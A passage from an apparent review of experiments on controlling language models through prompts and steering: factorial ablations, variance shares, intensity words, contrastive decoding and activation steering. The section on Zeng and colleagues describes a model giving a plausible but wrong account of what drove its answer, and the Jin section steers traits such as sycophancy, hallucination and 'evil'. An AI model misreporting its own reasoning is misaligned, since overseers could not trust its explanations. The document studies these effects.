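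Retrieved documents can contradict each other too, as when a search returns both the old manual and the new one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on such conflicts and found that they consistently favored the evidence that came earlier. They also found signs in the models' internal values that the models detect the conflict, even though their answers often fail to resolve it. The software usually determines the order of the passages, so a company could put the newest manual first. This would exploit the bias without removing it, and it would fail whenever an older document was correct.

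These experiments mainly test reach, and the results vary from fact to fact. A supplied document can change an agent's answer, but a developer can't count on it to do so for any particular question. Following documents more closely also doesn't always improve competence. An agent that accepts the manual's new meaning of E4 over its own memory may accept a misprint just as readily. Tests of retrieval therefore need some documents that are wrong, and separate scores for answering correctly and for citing the manual.

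## Experiments that vary several parts, or the model, at once

The effect of one part of a prompt can depend on which other parts are present, as it did for the debating agents of Bo and colleagues. Deleting the parts of a long prompt one at a time to see whether the score falls, though the obvious test, can therefore mislead researchers about which parts matter.

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) took codebooks that economists had written for human annotators and used them as system prompts. In one task, models read 493 messages from players in a voting game and rated the strategic thinking in each from 0 to 3. A rating counted as correct if it matched the label that two human annotators had agreed on. The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy.

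| | No worked examples | 13 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| One-line description of the task | 47.4% | 84.8% |
| Full codebook text | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Compared with the full prompt (bottom right), deleting the codebook text raises accuracy by 0.8 points, and deleting the examples lowers it by 2.7. Neither change is statistically significant, so someone who tested each deletion separately could conclude that both parts are dispensable. Deleting both lowers accuracy by 37 points, because the text and the examples explain the same categories and either one is enough.

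The effect of one part can also depend on another. When the category descriptions were short, adding an account of the voting game either hurt accuracy or barely helped. The account became useful once the prompt also explained the theory of strategic thinking. A developer who started from the short prompt and tried each addition separately would have rejected the account of the game.

A full factorial design avoids both mistakes by testing every on/off combination. Each added part doubles the number of combinations, from 4 with two parts to 32 with five, but every run contributes to the estimate for every part. With five parts, the average effect of each comes from comparing the 16 set-ups that include it with the 16 that don't. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tests all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into the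 language of the proof checker Lean, mostly by adding tool definitions to the system prompt or removing them.

The design also measures interaction, the amount by which the effects of two parts fail to add up. If $v_0$ is the score with neither part, $v_A$ and $v_B$ the scores with one, and $v_{AB}$ the score with both, the interaction is

$$I = v_{AB} - v_A - v_B + v_0.$$

The interaction between the codebook text and the examples is 84.0 − 81.3 − 84.8 + 47.4 = −34.7 points, nearly as large in magnitude as the gain from using both.

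### Dividing the credit

When parts overlap, it is unclear how much credit each deserves. One way to assign credit is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings. It is the average gain from adding a part, over every possible order of adding the parts.

Two parts can be added to the prompt in two orders. The codebook text raises the score by 33.9 points (81.3 − 47.4) when added first and lowers it by 0.8 when added after the examples. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 16.55. The examples add 37.4 points when added first and 2.7 when added second, for an average of 20.05. The two Shapley values sum to 36.6 points, the total gain from the shortest prompt to the fullest.

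The method is attractive because of that sum, which counts nothing twice and leaves nothing out. But no actual edit to the prompt changes the score by 16.55 points. The codebook text adds either 34 points or nothing, depending on what else is in the prompt, so anyone deciding whether to delete it needs the four original scores.

### Five parts of an agent

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five parts that developers often give to agents. Each was a short block of text in the system prompt:

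- Planning told the agent to plan its search for information before each action.
- Tool use described three commands, for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.
- Memory told it to keep track of the facts it had confirmed and those still missing.
- Structured reasoning set headings for each step, such as evidence and gaps.
- Reflection told it to ask itself after each step whether it had learned anything useful.

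The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 school math problems from GSM8K. The HotpotQA score is F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The GSM8K score is the share of correct answers.

| Parts in the prompt | HotpotQA, 8B model (mean of ten runs) | HotpotQA, 70B model (one run) | GSM8K, 8B model (one run) |
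|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 | 0.369 | 0.22 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.193 | 0.441 | 0.33 |
| Tools, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.220 | 0.441 | 0.43 |
| All five | 0.177 | 0.372 | 0.24 |

With the 8B model on HotpotQA, tool use alone beat all five parts together in eight of the ten runs. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Liu reports the difference as 32% of the five-part score. Adding the other four parts to a tools-only prompt would lower the score by 24%.

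The best combination depended on the task and the model. On the mathematics problems, three parts did far better than five, and tools alone did slightly worse than five. Adding reflection to tools hurt the 8B model on HotpotQA but helped the 70B model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice hardly mattered, as tools alone scored 0.396 and all five parts 0.398. Interference between parts may therefore mainly affect small models, though the evidence for larger models comes from single runs.

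Liu's broadest claim, that in every setting some smaller set of parts matched or beat all five, is weaker than it sounds because there are 31 smaller sets. If all 32 sets were equally good, the full set would come top only once in 32 tries on average. The ten-run comparison is better evidence. Liu picked tools alone because it had won the first run, but the difference is still barely significant when that run is left out. The 70B result has no such support, and its gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

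It is also unclear why the extra parts hurt. Liu rules out prompt length as the cause because two real parts scored 0.198, while meaningless padding of the same length scored 0.031. But the agent scored about 0.031 whenever it had no tools, so the comparison probably just shows that tools help. A fairer control would keep the tools and add padding.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about prompt control. First, software runs the tool component's searches and puts the results into the prompt, so switching the component on gives the agent new information as well as new instructions. The component also contains the command for submitting an answer, which Liu concedes partly explains the very low scores without it. Second, the study measures task success, not whether the agent followed each block's instructions. The planning block may have had perfect reach, producing exactly the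 planning it specified, and still lowered the score.

### Adding up or interacting

Liu's Shapley values for HotpotQA are +0.177 for tools, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Liu then checks how well the effects add up, with a main-effects model:

$$f(S) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its fixed contribution. This model explains 92% of the variance in the 32 scores. Allowing every pair of parts to interact raises the figure to 94% but makes the model worse at predicting scores left out of the fit. Liu concludes that developers can assess each part independently.

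The same paper reports that a part can often either help or hurt, depending on which other parts are in the prompt. Structured reasoning lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217 when added to tools alone, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when added to planning, tools and reflection. Liu concludes from such cases that no ranking of the parts can be reliable in general.

The two findings are compatible because one part dominates. A calculation from Liu's 32 scores shows that the presence of tools explains 86% of the variance by itself. The other four parts add only 6 points to reach the 92%. Among the 16 set-ups that include tools, which are the only ones worth using, the separate effects of the other four parts explain just 37% of the variance. So the main-effects model is good at predicting that an agent without a search command will fail, and poor at predicting which of the remaining parts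 to include. (Liu contrasts its fit with the 72% and 77% that Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, obtained for two models on an arithmetic task, and suggests that agent parts behave more systematically than ordinary prompt features. The tool switch is a simpler explanation.)

Interactions could explain the rest, but much of it may be noise. The 32 scores come from a single run, and the 16 scores with tools have a standard deviation of 0.039, about as much as one set-up's score varies from run to run. The set-up that scored 0.254 in the example above averaged only 0.170 over ten runs, so that reversal may be largely luck. Liu also singles out the combination of tools, structured reasoning and reflection as a synergy. In the single run, it scored 0.126 more than the effects of adding structured reasoning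 and reflection to tools separately would predict, but with ten-run averages the difference is only 0.045. Liu reports that none of the 20 largest reversals is significant on its own after correction for the number of tests.

Wording adds further uncertainty. When Liu rephrased the parts in three ways, the prompt with only the tools part beat the prompt with all five each time, by 3% to 20%. But the rankings of six set-ups correlated only weakly between versions, at 0.14 to 0.49.

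Adding parts one by one and keeping whatever helps most finds the best set-up on both of Liu's tasks, although Liu also warns that on GSM8K it would stop at tools alone. In the table's GSM8K scores, adding reflection raises accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best result. On HotpotQA the procedure does stop at tools, but that is the best set-up there. The procedure can still fail on other tasks, as the voting-game codebook shows.

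### Prompt, model or chance

A factorial experiment can treat the model as one more thing to vary. Researchers then often report what share of the variance in the results comes from each source. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and collected 100 replies for every pair of model and prompt. Their equation for a score is

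$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ tends to be from it, and $\beta_p$ is the same for prompt $p$. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is the effect specific to the combination of model $m$ and prompt $p$, and $\varepsilon_{mpr}$ is the variation between repeated replies. Dividing the variance of each term by the total variance gives that term's share.

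| Measure | Prompt | Model | Interaction | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of the ideas | 36% | 41% | 12% | 11% |
| Number of ideas | 4% | 51% | 11% | 34% |

None of the ten prompts asked for a particular number of ideas, as Haase and colleagues point out, so the second row doesn't show that prompts can't control how many a model gives. A prompt that said "give exactly five" would presumably have had a large effect. The first row also depends on the choice of prompts. Four of the ten were minor edits of the basic one, such as a version with spelling mistakes, and replacing them with more distinctive prompts would probably have raised the 36%.

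The interaction share reflects how much a prompt's effect changes from one model to another, which matters to a company that expects to switch models and wants the effect to persist. The chance share depends partly on how the software samples replies. Debevc and colleagues warn that always taking the most probable answer can hide a model's randomness and exaggerate its sensitivity to wording.

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a political questionnaire of 70 statements. Each model answered it ten times with no persona and ten times with each of 12 ideological personas in the system prompt, for a total of 63,700 responses. The personas covered four directions at three intensities, from moderate to radical. The system prompt explained 88% of the variance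 in economic scores and 93% in scores for progressive or traditional views. The choice of model explained under 3% of either, and the interaction between prompt and model explained 8% and 5%.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's share is large partly because they chose personas that span the ideological range. They maintain that the model's small share is a real finding, since it would have been larger if the models had not moved. The models did move a long way, by 24 to 33 points on average on scales of 0 to 100. But as long as models move, making the personas more extreme must also shrink the model's share.

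A small calculation with invented numbers shows this. Two models normally score 2 points above and 2 points below the average, which gives a variance of 4 between models. Chance adds a variance of 1. Two opposing prompts move both models by $d$ points, one up and one down, which gives a variance of $d^2$ between prompts. The prompt's share is then

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4 + 1}.$$

| Shift caused by each prompt | Prompt's share | Model's share | Chance |
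|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 4 points | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 10 points | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Only the experimenter's prompts differ across the three rows. The models, their usual views and the difference between those views stay the same. Because variance grows with the square of the shift, even a modest change in the choice of personas can change the conclusion from "the model matters most" to "the prompt matters most".

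The prompts in the real experiment varied just as widely. For DeepSeek, a neutral persona of the same length as the radical ones moved the scores by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 points for the four most extreme personas. Bućan and colleagues contrast their result with that of *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which audited 26 models with three political questionnaires. That study kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, and differences between models explained over 90% of the variance. A share of variance therefore depends on which prompts and which models were tested. The number of points a given prompt moves a given model's scores is more useful to someone who wants to steer that model.

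Bućan and colleagues also tested four personas that combined two positions, such as right-wing economics with strong individual liberty. The results suggest that a model's positions don't shift independently. The personas gave no view on tradition or progress, yet each model's score on that scale varied by 32 to 62 points across the four, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic scale. The authoritarian right-wing persona moved all seven models to the traditional side. Some of this may come from the questionnaire, if its statements mix the two subjects.

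### Ordinary personas and ordinary wording

If extreme personas inflate the prompt's share, that share should be smaller with everyday personas. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested this with five personas from a public dataset and two personality questionnaires. They wrote the prompt for each persona in 625 ways by combining five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the question and the answer labels (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). They read the probability of each answer directly from 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

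For many questions, these supposedly meaningless variations explained more of the differences in the answers than the choice of persona did. The instructions and the answer labels usually had larger effects than paraphrases of the persona or the question. Larger models followed the persona more closely, but even the 14-billion-parameter models failed on some questions. Interactions between the parts left much of the variation unexplained. A description of someone's job and hobbies gives a model little information for answering a question about anxiety. Schwager and colleagues note that their personas may include too little about personality to determine the answers, which fits the calculation above.

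Prompt wording is therefore a choice that can affect a study's conclusions. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh examined this with a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under every defensible combination of choices and shows how the result varies. They had six models stand in for human respondents and answer three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. They varied the model, persona, question framing, sampling temperature and other choices.

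A simple persona reliably produced the expected direction of difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans, in 95% of the combinations for two questions and 83% for the third. But on the better-posed questions, the simulated parties were about 1.7 to 2.2 times as far apart as the real ones. Question framing explained 16% of the variance on gun control, compared with 6.5% for the model, while on the other two questions the model mattered most.

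How much of the explained variance each factor accounts for can change with the task, even when the models and the kinds of prompt stay the same. Çelebi and Penczynski also had their four models decide whether chat messages contained a promise. The choice of model accounted for 98% of the explained variance in that task, whereas the detail of the classification instructions accounted for 58% with the voting-game messages. They suggest that models already learn what a promise is in training, but the scale of strategic thinking is a technical idea that has to be explained in the prompt.

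### Finding the part that mattered

A developer puzzled by a single reply wants to know only which part of the prompt caused it. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, use ablation to find out. They split a prompt into three components, remove each in turn, and sample several replies each time. They treat the component whose removal changes the answer most often as the most influential. Then, in a separate query, they ask the model to name the most influential component.

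One example is a word problem about two people doing a 360-piece puzzle. One places 4 pieces a minute and the other places 2, so together they need one hour. The prompt asks for the answer in hours and ends with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored that instruction and answered 1 in all five samples.

| Component removed | Answers in five samples | Share changed |
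|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The request for hours was the most influential component. When asked which component had the most influence, the model named the instruction to give a smaller number, reasoning that it would have obeyed and answered something like 0.5. It based this answer on the instruction's wording and failed to predict that it would disobey. Agents asked to explain their behavior may give similarly plausible but wrong explanations.

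However, six leading models at the time picked the correct component in 81% of cases on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. Zeng and colleagues consider a comparison with guessing too generous, because a model can score well just by giving the answer that is usually correct. Across all nine types of question in their benchmark, the best of 18 models beat that strategy by only 0.147, on a scale where perfect knowledge could add at most 1.

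Models were also not consistently more accurate about themselves than other models were about them. On the related question of how likely an edit was to change a Llama model's answer, a trained Qwen model could make better predictions than the Llama model itself. A developer might therefore learn as much from asking a stronger model as from asking the agent itself.

The ablation test for the correct answer can understate a component's importance. In the puzzle example, removing every number from the problem changed the answer in only one of five samples, because the model happened to fall back on a guess of one hour. The numbers therefore count as a minor influence, although nobody could solve the problem without them. Ablation also removes one component at a time, so it would miss the overlap in the voting-game codebook, where deleting either the text or the examples barely affected accuracy.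 With three components, testing every combination takes only four more set-ups than Zeng and colleagues used.

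## Experiments on setting the strength of a behaviour

Most of the experiments so far compared prompts with and without a role or a document. Many applications need a behaviour at a particular strength. The dishwasher company may want its agent to sound fairly formal, and a social scientist may want a simulated investor who is slightly cautious. The component weights of Bo and colleagues looked adjustable by degree but only selected one of three written instructions. Other researchers have asked models for a level directly, in numbers or in words, and measured the result.

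For a yes-or-no behaviour such as citing the manual, software can get an intermediate rate by choosing between two prompts at random, as in the two-coin example. This doesn't work for formality. A company that wants moderately formal replies doesn't want a mixture of stiff and chatty ones, so the model itself has to produce the middle level.

### Which levels a model can reach

*GenCtrl*, an Apple study by Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), applies control theory to this problem, as Bhargava and colleagues did to single tokens. It measures a property of the whole reply, such as its length or formality, to determine which levels a user can obtain from nearly any starting point. These levels form the "controllable set".

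Their example has four possible openings to a conversation (an empty one, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey") and ten possible requests, one for each sentence length from 1 to 10 words. Suppose that lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each obtainable after three of the four openings, and the other lengths after fewer. If a developer accepts failure after a quarter of the openings, the controllable set is 2, 3, 5 and 8. A length counts as obtainable after an opening if any of the ten requests produces it, so a model that always writes five words when asked for six can still reach five. Calibration, meaning whether the model produces the length requested, therefore has to be measured separately.

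The researchers estimate the set by drawing requests at random, and they can say how many draws are enough. Sort the possible levels into $N$ bins, and consider a bin that comes up with probability at least $p$ on each draw. The chance that $m$ draws all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any such bin is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the researcher needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

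With 10 bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, this requires 104 draws. If a level has still not appeared, the researcher can be 95% confident that it comes up less than 5% of the time. This is a practical way to rule out reach, but only for the kinds of request that the researcher sampled. A differently worded request might still succeed.

In the main language experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three models for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored each story. When a story missed the target, the model received an automatic message saying whether the story was too formal or too informal and giving the requested and actual scores. This continued for up to five turns.

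A model counted as fully controllable if it could reach every level to within 0.1 after at least 90% of openings. Without examples in the first request, no model was fully controllable within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal writing. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B followed the requested values more closely than Gemma3-4B, with a median error of 0.09.

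In a test of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without examples, larger models were better calibrated, but most of the improvement came at the small end. The 14-billion-parameter model still had an average error of about 0.25. Cheng and colleagues compare this with random output, which would have an average error of 0.33. A model that ignored every request and always wrote at a formality of 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25. The 14-billion-parameter model's formality did rise with the requested level, but its average error was no better.

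Part of the problem may be that a model can't infer what 0.7 means on a particular scorer's scale. A human writer would have to guess too. Examples show what the numbers mean, which could be why they helped. But the corrective messages also carried this information, and the models used it poorly, often overshooting the target. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, the overshoot was more visible with examples than without.

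On tasks with a familiar scale, such as producing a string of 1 to 10 characters, the same Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated. So how well a model can set the strength of a behaviour depends on the task. The models are also small and far less capable than the leading ones of 2026, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't transfer to a new set of requests, openings or measurements.

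### Intensity words and numbered levels

People usually ask for more or less of something in words. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested ten such words, from "slightly" to "drastically", on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model newer than the ones in the Apple study. The model received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a percentage with a tool. Tabach ran each version 30 times.

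The ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50% every time when the model always chose its most probable output. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", and the five stronger words gave between 60% and 70%. Tabach suggests that the model read "moderately" as advice to keep things moderate. As with the weights of Bo and colleagues, the scale had fewer steps than it appeared to have, although here nobody had programmed them.

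In a second version, the prompt also stated the current percentage. When that was 0% or 5%, strong words produced values about 40 percentage points higher than weak ones. At 50% the gap was 5 points, and at 75% all ten words gave 80%. Tabach concludes that the context matters far more than the word, since the starting value accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in the results. This is partly a result of the setup. Any increase from 75% has to end above 75%, so the starting value would explain much of the variation even if the model interpreted every word perfectly. People probably also mean a smaller change by "significantly" when there is less room to increase.

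The model's behaviour near the limit is harder to justify. At a starting value of 89%, it made no change in 121 of 300 runs, usually explaining that the percentages had to add up to 100. Weak words still produced small increases, several strong words always produced none, and "drastically" usually pushed the value to the maximum. Asking for a larger increase could therefore produce a smaller one. Tabach ranked the ten words without human answers for comparison, so the model may not be wrong where it orders neighbouring words differently.

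When the prompt gave an exact number, the model set that number. A developer can avoid the problem for settings that have a natural unit, such as a budget or a word limit, by converting words to numbers in the software, but tone and personality have no such unit.

Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, tried to create one for personality by combining numbers with adjectives. They took 16 traits from an established questionnaire for people and defined five levels of each. For warmth, level 1 includes "mildly warm", level 3 "friendly" and level 5 "extremely warm". The prompt listed the adjectives, named the level to adopt, and asked the model questions such as how often it cheers people up, with answers from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 11,520 questions. Their scores for the chosen traits rose smoothly across levels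 1, 3 and 5, the only levels tested.

This is weak evidence of a dial, because a model told to operate at level 5 can score perfectly by answering 5, whatever it would do in a conversation. Chittem and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaire answers may not capture deeper behavioural tendencies. They cite earlier work by Serapio-García and others (2023) that supported the reliability and validity of personality scores for language models. But a reliable score can still measure only what models report about themselves. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies, by Gupta and others and by Han and others, as showing that self-reports and generated behaviour capture different things.

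Changing one trait also changed others. Raising warmth lowered reserve and distrust in all three models. Chittem and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned how human traits correlate. But the prompt had told the models that adjusting one trait might affect the others, which may have led them to work out a plausible pattern.

### Turning up the system prompt

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, leave the wording alone and change how strongly it affects each word of the reply. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Dong and colleagues run the model twice for each token, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant".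 They then exaggerate the difference:

$$p_\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big).$$

Here $z^{\text{sys}}$ and $z^{\text{def}}$ are the scores with the custom and default prompts, respectively, and $\alpha$ is the dial setting. At $\alpha = 0$, the model follows the custom prompt as usual.

In one of their examples, a model that is supposed to play a six-year-old gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees. Suppose only three words could start its reply, with these invented scores.

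| First word | Score, default prompt | Score, child prompt | Score, α = 1 | Probability, α = 0 | Probability, α = 1 | Probability, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 6 | 5 | 4 | 67% | 9% | 0.2% |
| Really | 3 | 4 | 5 | 24% | 24% | 5% |
| Dunno | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9% | 67% | 95% |

The child prompt raised the score of "Dunno" by 3 points and lowered the score of "Iron" by 1, but that wasn't enough to make the model sound like a child. Adding the same difference again puts "Dunno" ahead of "Iron". If a prompt doesn't change the scores, there is no difference to add, so the method can strengthen an instruction but can't replace it.

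Although $\alpha$ can be varied smoothly, most of its effect on the probabilities happens over a short range. In the example, the log-odds of "Dunno" against "Iron" are $-2 + 4\alpha$, so the probabilities follow the same S-shaped curve as in the model of Bigelow and colleagues. The formula can also apply an instruction at half strength, which wording can't do. At $\alpha = -1$ the custom prompt cancels out and only the default is left, so $\alpha = -0.5$ is halfway between the two prompts. Dong and colleagues report results only for $\alpha \geq 0$, because they were interested in models that follow their prompts too weakly.

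The experiments covered five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On a benchmark of formatting and length rules, $\alpha = 1$ raised accuracy for all five, by between 1 and 8.5 percentage points. The reported average gain is 5.2 points, but the figures in the table average about 3. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 lowered the scores. The method also made Qwen-2.5-7B less sensitive to wording. Across five versions of the same system prompts, its accuracy varied by 7 points at $\alpha = 0$ and by less than 4 at $\alpha = 1$.

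The effects were larger when the instruction conflicted with a model's training to be helpful. Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of problems when told to imitate a student who is weak at mathematics. This fell to 31.5% at $\alpha = 1$ and 11% at $\alpha = 2$. The right score depends on the student, and the benchmark has no target, so these results show that the method can lower accuracy a lot, but not that it can set accuracy to a chosen level. A better test asked the models to write like people of four different ages. Qwen-2.5-14B's average error fell from 3.4 school grades to 1.8 at $\alpha = 2$. This is a clear improvement, but a text for six-year-olds would still be poor if it were almost two grades too hard.

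Side effects appeared when the models had to act as specialists and refuse questions outside their field. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. The last column covers off-topic questions written to trick the model into answering.

| Prompt used for contrast | α | Accepts questions in its field | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
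| Default assistant | 1 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 |
| Default assistant | 2 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| Overly helpful assistant | 3 | 96.2 | 62.8 | 4.8 |

Using the default prompt as the contrast mostly made the model refuse more often. At $\alpha = 2$ it refused more than half of the questions it was supposed to answer. Acceptance also fell in the other four models, although one passage of the paper describes it as stable. The last row comes from a version that replaces the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. This version produced the 45-point gain that Dong and colleagues highlight, with little drop in acceptance of legitimate questions. But it barely helped with the trick questions, and with Qwen-2.5-7B it lowered refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 65.5% to 53.4%.

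The method roughly doubles the computation for each reply. It also needs the model's scores for every possible token under both prompts, which is why Dong and colleagues used open models. A company can't use the method if it rents a model through an interface that returns only text.

### Calibrating a setting inside the model

Activation steering already has an adjustable strength, but its values don't correspond to defined levels of behaviour. Jin and colleagues trained a small network that reads a description of a trait and shifts the internal values of a fixed model accordingly, with one setting for how far. They then tried a range of settings on ten questions, had a model judge score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, and fitted a non-decreasing curve relating the setting to the score. To get a score of 60, the software uses the setting at which the curve reaches 60.

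Qwen3-8B was asked to answer ten other questions with sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) at levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and its answers scored 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on average. At 20 it called a question about modern architecture "a nuanced one", and at 80 it opened with "Oh, absolutely!". The full test covered seven traits at these four levels, or 28 requests per model.

| Model | Requests within the curve's range | Average error on those | In range, with coherent answers |
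|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 points | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 points | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 points | 13 |

These errors are small for a 100-point scale, but they leave out the levels that the method could not reach. Gemma has the lowest error, but that figure covers only half of the requests. The steering could only add a trait, so any level below the model's normal behaviour was out of range. That is probably why each model could reach only one of the four levels of optimism. Gemma reached no level of "hallucinating", the trait of stating invented facts with confidence. Some high levels were also out of range, such as 60 and 80 for "evil" on Llama. Even within the range, some errors were large. A request for "hallucinating" at 20 gave 38 on Llama.

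The curve applies to only one version of one model. To reach a sycophancy target of 60, Qwen3-8B needed a setting of 1.49 at first and 0.87 after some further training of the steering network. The targets are averages over many answers, so a single reply can be far from the target. The main comparisons are with other steering methods, and none involves a prompt.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with prompting, using Llama-3.3-70B. In one game, an agent chooses between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of a larger prize. Someone who cares only about the average outcome would start gambling when the prize passes 100. The unprompted agents started at about 125, so they were somewhat cautious, as people often are.

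A prompt describing the agent as "barely risky" changed nothing. With "slightly risky", the agents gambled for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens when they could have taken a certain 50. The researchers then steered the model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal values into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable idea. When they strengthened two features related to risk, the agents switched to gambling once the prize reached about 75 tokens. Strengthening the features further lowered that point to 65 to 70. Fan and colleagues conclude that basic prompting has unpredictable, all-or-nothing effects, while steering gives finer control.

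Two adverbs are a small sample, but the researchers also tried a prompt they could vary more gradually. They put six worked examples before the task and varied how many showed an agent taking the gamble, from none to all. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101. Both options are worth the same on average at 100, so the examples, which included reasoning, may have led the model to do the arithmetic. Asking the model to reason step by step, without examples, made it more cautious, with a switching point of about 140.

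The same method worked in another game, in which someone else divides 100 tokens and the agent decides whether to accept its share. Changing the mix of examples moved the smallest share that agents would accept from about 10 to 40 tokens in graded steps. Prompting is therefore not always all-or-nothing, and Fan and colleagues agree, noting that steering's advantage depends on the trait.

The most precise results came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell risky choices from safe ones using the model's internal values. Adding the probe's learned direction to those values let the researchers set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. They found the right strengths by searching within this game, so that error is for strengths tuned to one task. They did not test the obvious prompt, an instruction to gamble only when the prize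 is above 75. Judging by Tabach's result with exact numbers, it would probably work. It would be useless for a simulation, because the researcher would be dictating the choice the agent was meant to make, but it would suit a company that wants an agent to follow a spending rule.

On creative tasks, steering worked less well than asking the model to reason first. Five model judges gave scores out of 10 to lists of uses for a brick. Asking for reasoning first raised the score by 1.5 points, while strengthening creativity features lowered it by 0.2.

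### Why prompting wins some comparisons

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested prompting, fine-tuning and a range of steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts in each of several test sets. Prompting was the best way to get a concept into a reply. Fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

The scoring helps to explain why this is compatible with the results on dials. A model judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for answering the request and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. A reply with 2, 2 and 1 points gets

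$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1} = 1.5,$$

and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. The steering methods first get to choose their best strength on a separate set of instructions. The benchmark therefore measures whether a method can produce a concept without ruining the reply. It has no request for a little of a concept, so a prompt that worked only at full strength would lose nothing. Prompting can be better at reach while a measured steering curve is better at calibration.

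Results also depend on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) arranges its concepts in three levels. The broadest level sets what to express, such as autonomy. The next sets how to express it, for instance by describing decisions as the speaker's own. The narrowest requires exact wording, such as the term "self-authored". The table shows the personality scores for Gemma-2-9B. Each score is again a harmonic mean of concept, instruction and fluency, but out of 4.

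| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Steering with a trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

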